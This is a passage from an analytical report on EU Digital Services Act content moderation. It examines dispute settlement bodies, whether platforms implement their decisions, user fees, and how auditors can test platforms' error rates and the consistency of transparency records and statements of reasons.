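Another body, User Rights in Berlin, had a similar problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those that involved a substantive legal review. Of the disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to send that content, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, almost always for the user.

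Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two. Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" for failing to cooperate on suspended accounts. Eder and colleagues partly support this explanation. On some platforms, staff struggle to find the relevant data because moderation decisions are hard to trace from start to finish. But platforms have little reason to fix the problem, because a default decision does not bind them.

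Missing evidence affects suspensions most. The Centre asks for the last piece of content that led to the suspension, but platforms have sometimes sent only the user's profile bio. Some platforms have also argued, incorrectly in the Centre's view, that the Act's dispute procedure does not cover repeated sharing of content that may break the rules.

A ban based on a behaviour score would be even harder to review. If a player like Nadia loses access to ranked play after hundreds of small deductions, her last match may contain nothing that explains the penalty. A reviewer would need every report that lowered her score, the weight of each one, and a way to see that the same four people filed most of them.

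The Centre's reviews took 65 days on average in the earlier period and now take about two weeks less. A player would finish a two-week mute before the decision arrived, so only the operator's own review can be fast enough to help with short sanctions.

### Whether platforms obey

A decision in the user's favour takes effect only when the platform implements it. The Act requires platforms to deal with the dispute bodies in good faith and to report what share of the bodies' decisions they implement. Appeals Centre Europe nevertheless finds it unclear how far platforms implement its decisions.

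User Rights asks platforms what they did and publishes the answers. Eder and colleagues report that platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of disputes overall, close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include disputes in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. They also report that the person who complained got what they wanted in 69% of disputes with TikTok, 53% with LinkedIn and below 7% with Meta.

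Two employees of User Rights and three of Tremau, which sells moderation software, wrote the article, so they have an interest in platforms cooperating more. But that interest does not easily explain the gap between TikTok and Meta, since the same body measured both. A user who wins against Meta can probably best use the decision as an argument elsewhere. Eder and colleagues suggest a well-reasoned decision might encourage someone to go to court.

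### Who should pay for a second opinion

Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven bodies are free for users and that platforms pay whether they win or lose. They argue that this rewards the number of disputes over their quality. The Act permits a nominal fee, but users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges loses business to those that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee at its launch but never charged it. Hungary's body charged about ten euros until the regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026.

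A refundable fee works by discouraging weak cases. Let *q* be the user's chance of winning, *V* the value of winning to them, and *f* a fee that they get back if they win. Complaining is worthwhile if

*qV* > (1 − *q*)*f*, which rearranges to *q* > *f*/(*V* + *f*).

If someone values getting a post back at 20 euros and the fee is five euros, refunded if they win, they should complain only if their chance of winning is above 20%. With no fee, any chance is enough.

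Sullivan and colleagues rely on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, who recreated content moderation as a game. Platforms in the game made more accurate decisions when users could take disputes to an outside body. But complainants paid a substantial fee that they got back only if they won, and the outside body's decisions bound the platform. The Act as it now works has neither feature. The experiment therefore supports binding decisions at least as much as it supports fees.

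A fee would also burden some people and organisations more than others. Someone with little money might give up a good case rather than pay five euros. An organisation that contested the 1,433 decisions to leave up hate speech would have paid more than 7,000 euros in advance and lost about 2,100 of it, although it gained nothing for itself by winning.

Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Sullivan and colleagues write from their experience with a working group of platforms, which pay the fees. The dispute bodies have their own association, and ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026) lists "a stable financial foundation" among its aims. Some evidence suggests that free access brings in many unsuitable cases. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 of them as inadmissible. But about half of the rejected cases fell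 outside the Act's scope, which suggests that many people misunderstood the procedure, and clearer information might help them more than a fee would.

*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside report for the European Commission, lists five problem areas: fees, which decisions the dispute settlement bodies may review, how platforms share case information, how platforms tell users about the bodies, and whether platforms implement the bodies' decisions. Its summary concludes that the system works and is still developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical links and cooperation in good faith. The study does not judge whether any platform has broken the law.

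### Mistakes that appeals correct and disputes they leave open

Some sanctions are reversed because of a mistake about what happened, and others because of a fault in the detection system. In a third kind of dispute, the system worked as its makers intended, and the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about the rule.

| What went wrong | Examples | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Error of fact | Facebook removed a photograph that complied with its nudity rule | Someone looks at the evidence |
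| Fault in the system | Discord's bug and the anti-cheat errors in Call of Duty and Apex Legends | Engineers find the fault and reverse every sanction it caused |
| Dispute about the norm | The argument over "itasha" designs in Forza Horizon 6 | Whoever writes the rule decides what it should cover |

Facebook removed a photograph by a Czech artist who takes nude pictures, although Meta's rules allowed it because the nipples were blurred. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the photograph and recommended restoring it for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026. Resolving the appeal did not require deciding how much nudity Facebook should permit.

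Platforms correct many of their mistakes once someone points them out. Before ruling, some dispute bodies send the user's explanation to the platform and let it reverse its decision. Such reversals ended 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, although the share was over half for one platform and around 2% for another. Some platforms may reverse a decision because contesting the case is not worth the effort, so a reversal is not always an admission of error.

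Courts can also examine evidence, and a Battlefield 6 player has won a case over a sanction. Few people sue, because for most a lawsuit costs far more than the account is worth, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many sanctions are wrong.

Faults in a system are harder to spot from a single appeal. Ricochet, Call of Duty's anti-cheat software, searched for fixed phrases associated with cheating programs, such as "Trigger Bot". A hacker told TechCrunch in 2024 that he had got thousands of innocent players banned by sending them private messages containing one of these phrases. Activision said it had disabled a workaround that affected a small number of legitimate accounts, and had restored those accounts. A reviewer checking one player's file would have seen that the software had found the phrase, and might have upheld the ban. The fault becomes visible when someone compares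 many appeals and notices that players with nothing else against them all triggered the same detection.

Once engineers find such a fault, they can undo its effects for everyone, including people who never complained. Discord's bug caused about 8,200 wrongful bans. If 40% of the people banned had appealed and the company had reinstated only them, more than 4,900 would have stayed banned. An operator that finds a fault through appeals should therefore search its records for every sanction with the same cause.

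In the Forza Horizon 6 dispute, by contrast, players argue about which itasha (cars decorated with anime or game characters) the racing game should accept. Suppose a moderator removes a design that shows a character in a swimsuit, and the player appeals. They disagree about whether a rule against suggestive content should cover a drawing that is ordinary in itasha culture. A sharper image or a better classifier would not help, because both can already see the same picture. A reviewer whose job is to apply the existing rule can only repeat the operator's answer.

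The friend in the voice channel faces the same obstacle, because he admits the remark and objects to the rule. He can argue under the Act's test that the rule, properly read, does not cover banter, or that a mute is too severe. But if the rule plainly forbids the remark, a careful reviewer will uphold the mute every time, and anyone judging the system by its reversal rate will count each of those decisions as a success.

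Some cases fall between an error and a dispute about the norm. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, then accepted Appeals Centre Europe's finding that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. The reviewers had to interpret "degrade" but did not change the rule. Enough such decisions can gradually settle what a vague word means. Platforms are supposed to consider users' fundamental rights when they apply their terms, which gives reviewers some room to reject a very harsh reading.

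An operator can learn which rules are contested from the appeals it rejects. For each clause of its code, it could count how many people object to the rule itself. If most people sanctioned for insults between friends object to the rule, the operator should send those cases to the people who can change it.

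## Platform records: what an auditor can and cannot check

An outside auditor who wants to know how often an operator sanctions people wrongly may look first at its appeals. If the operator's own reviewers admit 2,000 mistakes on appeal, it made at least that many. But the share of appeals that succeed does not show what share of all sanctions were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal.

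### What reversals can prove

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, build a test on this observation. The authors, who work at Meta, count the removals that a platform reversed on appeal, *R*. Some reversals may not be genuine admissions of error, for example if the platform restored a post as a favour. If such cases make up at most a share *e* of the reversals, wrongful removals number at least (1 − *e*)*R*. Suppose the platform made *D* removals and had declared that at most a share *b* of them would be wrongful. It missed its limit if

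(1 − *e*)*R*/*D* > *b*.

In the paper's example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has declared an error limit of 3%, or 30,000 removals. It exceeded the limit unless more than 36.2% of the reversals (1 − 30,000/47,000) were not admissions of error. The auditor therefore does not need to know *e* exactly, and to dispute the finding on this ground, the platform would have to argue that the share was that high.

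Differences in who appeals cannot produce a false finding. If many people with a good case don't appeal, the number of reversals, *R*, falls further below the true number of mistakes, but never exceeds it. The auditor can also start before all the reversals have arrived, because the count only grows. A platform on course for 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 when about 64% of them have arrived.

The test requires every reversal in the records to belong to one of the removals in *D* and count only once. If an operator compares March's reversals with March's removals, some of the reversals will concern posts it removed in January. Agarwal and colleagues think such mismatches are the most likely explanation when the test finds a problem, so an auditor should rule them out first. Reviewers must also have judged the same evidence by the same policy and standard as the original decision. A reviewer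 who restores a post because the user sent new evidence has not admitted an error, so that case belongs in *e*. The platform must also have set *b* before it knew the outcomes, as a limit for this set of removals rather than a long-run average or a goal.

A reversal rate below the limit does not prove that the rate of wrongful sanctions is below it. Suppose the limit is 3%, and 5,000 of an operator's 100,000 sanctions were wrongful, but it reversed only 2,000 of them. From the reversals, an auditor can establish only that at least 2% were wrongful, although the true rate is 5%. An operator can also stay below the limit by allowing fewer appeals. If it lets people appeal only 2% of its sanctions, reversals cannot exceed 2%, however many sanctions were wrongful.

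Auditors can use user reports to run a similar test for missed violations. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, and later removes another 140,000 only after users report them. It initially caught at most 1,000,000 of at least 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%, so it fell short of a 95% target. This holds only if the first number includes removals by every system that removes such posts, and if the later removals correct earlier mistakes.

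An auditor needs a random sample to learn about sanctions that nobody appealed. Agarwal and colleagues show that the auditor cannot detect bad moderation by checking whether reversals on appeal exceed the highest error rate that the sample makes plausible. If moderation gets worse and the sample reflects that, the highest plausible rate rises too, and reversals stay below it. Reversals above that rate therefore point to a fault in the sample or the records.

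The paper is theoretical. Agarwal and colleagues did not apply any of these tests to a platform's records.

### Wrongful by the platform's own policy

In this test, "wrongful" means contrary to the platform's own policy. An auditor can therefore use it to show that a platform applies its policy badly, but not that the policy is a poor interpretation of the norm.

Suppose a game's operator mutes 100,000 players, 20,000 of them for remarks like "You are garbage, go back to the tutorial" between friends. The game's rule plainly forbids such remarks, although most players would allow them. Reviewers who follow the rule uphold all 20,000 mutes, so these mutes add nothing to *R*. By the standard of most players, at least 20% of all the mutes were wrongful, but the operator could truthfully report staying within a 3% limit.

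Some misreadings of the policy also go uncounted. The people who review appeals usually have the same rulebook and training as those who check the automated system. If they all read "insult" more broadly than the policy's writers intended, they will uphold the mistakes on appeal and miss them when judging a random sample.

### What the Digital Services Act makes public

Under the Digital Services Act, outsiders can check three main kinds of record: statements of reasons, transparency reports and independent audits. Statements of reasons are the most detailed. When a platform restricts someone's content or account, it must tell them what it did, which facts and which law or term of service it relied on, whether it used automation, and how they can challenge the decision.

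Online platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database leaves out the moderated content and the options for redress. A reader can therefore learn that a platform removed a comment as harassment, but cannot read the comment and judge whether it was. The Commission's *API and Schema* lists no field in a public statement for a toxicity score, a threshold, a model version or the result of an appeal.

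In six months of 2026, 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements and marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. These totals probably reflect moderation of shops more than moderation of conversation, since the eight largest social media platforms submitted only 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

The largest platforms must also publish transparency reports twice a year, with totals for sanctions and appeals. Since the second half of 2025 they have had to use a common template that includes the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the system caught. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content but a recall of only 0.15%. If about 1.1% of content broke the rules, a system that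 removed nothing would have had almost the same accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act requires platforms to publish such figures only after the fact. Platforms don't have to declare an error limit in advance, so outsiders have no *b* to test. The Act also leaves "accuracy" undefined. A platform may calculate it as the share of decisions that were not overturned on appeal, then improve the figure by rejecting more appeals. Requiring platforms to declare a limit would help, but they would be tempted to set a generous one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring them to publish the limit they use internally.

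Independent audits are the third kind of record. Each of the largest platforms must hire an auditor at least once a year to check whether it complies with the Act. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that 19 providers published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024, some of which used compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), auditors reviewed the duty to assess and reduce risks to society by checking whether platforms had documented a formal process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. An auditor can confirm that such a process exists without judging whether a threshold is fair.

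According to Gjorgjiev (2026), 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion in the second round of audits, and only one received a fully positive opinion. Yet the share of individual obligations with a positive opinion rose from 72% to 79%. Both results are possible if one failed obligation is enough for a negative overall opinion. The percentages come from KPMG, which itself carries out audits under the Act. Zornetta (2026) studied reports on 19 platforms and search engines for *Beyond Self-Reporting* and found that auditors had serious difficulty verifying what platforms disclose.

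### Records that do not match

An outsider can at least compare a platform's records with each other. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) does this for the second half of 2025. The table shows how many sanctions each platform imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and the two columns should match.

| Platform | Transparency Database | Transparency report |
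|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The automation labels are no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, yet it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible. The Commission calculated its 43% figure by adding up labels like these.

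A mismatch between the two records does not show which is right, or that either misstates how a platform moderates. A platform may count differently in each, for example by treating an account suspension as one decision in one record and as many in the other. Trujillo and colleagues also cannot detect sanctions that a platform left out of both records. But an auditor needs a reliable *D* to apply the reversal test, and for YouTube the two candidate values differ by a factor of about 176.

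Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (*From Reports to Reality*, 2025) found similar problems in Instagram's reports from before the common template. Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations for one period, while the database contained 12.6 million. For the next period, it reported 18.5 million, while the database contained 23.7 million. Between the two reports, removals for bullying and harassment fell by 59% without an explanation. A reader cannot tell whether people bullied each other less, Instagram raised its threshold for removal, or staff moved some posts to another category.

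### Reasons that explain little

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that 99.8% of early statements cited the platform's own terms and not the law. Such a statement can still be specific if it cites the exact clause, but many did not. Facebook gave the same ground for every breach, a violation of "sections 3.2 of our terms of service". In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok described the facts with one sentence, which said only that the decision followed its own investigation.

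Newer statements have the same weakness. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, nearly all from a single day in November 2026. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Some only repeated the category, and one had the French word for "empty" in the required field for facts. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

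Platforms must also assign each statement one category from a fixed list, and they most often choose "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, attribute this partly to the list itself. The catch-all category has its own keywords for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Every breach of a specific ban is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can truthfully choose the catch-all for almost anything. An operator that muted the friend for "garbage" could arguably file the case under harmful speech, cyber violence or the catch-all.

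Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to sort the published terms of 31 services into these categories, and 21% of its labels were the catch-all. This is much weaker evidence, because a human reader agreed with only 12% of the catch-all labels in a sample. The paper treats the 99.8% as the share of statements in the catch-all category, but that figure counts every statement that cites a platform's terms, including those that name a specific harm.

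### What one decision record must preserve

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, reproduce it and challenge it. He derives ten questions from these four uses and asks which of them a reader can answer from the database's fields. The middle column shows how an operator might answer them for the friend's mute.

| Question | Invented record of the mute | Can the public database hold the answer? |
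|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | A teammate reported the remark as toxic | In part |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | The remark is an insult, but its target is a friend who laughed | No |
| What material did the decision use? | The voice transcript and the list of people in the channel | Yes |
| Who or what decided? | The operator's language model, without human review | Yes |
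| Which rule applied, and how? | The rule against insults that strangers can hear; a stranger was present | Yes |
| What is the result, and how long does it last? | No public voice chat for 24 hours | Yes |
| What does the result not establish? | That the speaker meant to hurt anyone | In part |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The stranger really was in the channel | No |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the stored transcript, prompt and model version | No |
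| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | An appeal form that accepts objections to the facts, the reading and the rule | No |

The second question matters most when a norm is contested. If the record gives only "insult" as the reason, a reviewer cannot tell that the case was disputed. If it also mentions the friendship and the laugh, the reviewer can see that the verdict depends on whose experience the rule protects. The seventh question matters when a mute also lowers a behaviour score, because other systems may then treat a verdict on one remark as a verdict on the person. The missing answer about challenges is less serious than it looks, because the Act requires platforms to give that information directly to the sanctioned person.

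Software can check that an operator has filled in every field, but only a reader can judge whether the answers are specific enough to use. Neither can determine from the record alone whether it is true. Brandes changed a split vote to a unanimous one in an invented record, and the record still passed all his automated checks. To catch such a change, an auditor needs evidence the decision-maker did not write, such as the original votes or a recording of the match.

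A sufficient record can also describe a bad decision. In another of Brandes' invented cases, a system applied a rule to evidence that did not meet the rule's conditions, and a reader could find the mistake by working through the record. The questions do not test whether the rule is good, but a player who knows which rule the operator applied can at least object to it.

### The records behind the six choices

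To examine the values in a sanctioning system, an auditor needs records of all six choices that turn a rule into a penalty. The last column describes what large platforms publish, mostly because of the Act. The Act does not require games outside its scope to publish any of these records.

| Choice | Record that would expose it | Do platforms publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| What conduct the rule covers | Every dated version of the rule, the definitions or policy prompt that the system applied, and test cases with expected verdicts | Partly. The Commission keeps a public archive of the largest platforms' terms, but some platforms, such as Bluesky, keep their moderators' detailed rules private |
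| Whose judgement settles unclear cases | Who the raters were, their instructions and their separate labels, or who wrote the policy prompt | Hardly at all. Reports count moderators by language, but the database has no field for raters |
| What context counts as evidence | A list of what the system could see, and the evidence for each decision | Partly. Statements must describe the facts, but often do so with a stock sentence, and the database leaves out the content |
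| What threshold triggers a sanction | The score, threshold and model version for each decision, and an error limit set in advance | No. Most reports give precision and recall, but only after the fact |
| How sanctions escalate | The scale of penalties, and the earlier offences that counted towards each sanction | Partly. Statements give the type of sanction and can give its end date, but have no field for earlier offences |
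| Who can reverse them | Who reviewed each appeal, what they had the power to change, and the result, linked to the original decision | Partly. Reports give total appeals and reversals, but the database does not link results to statements |
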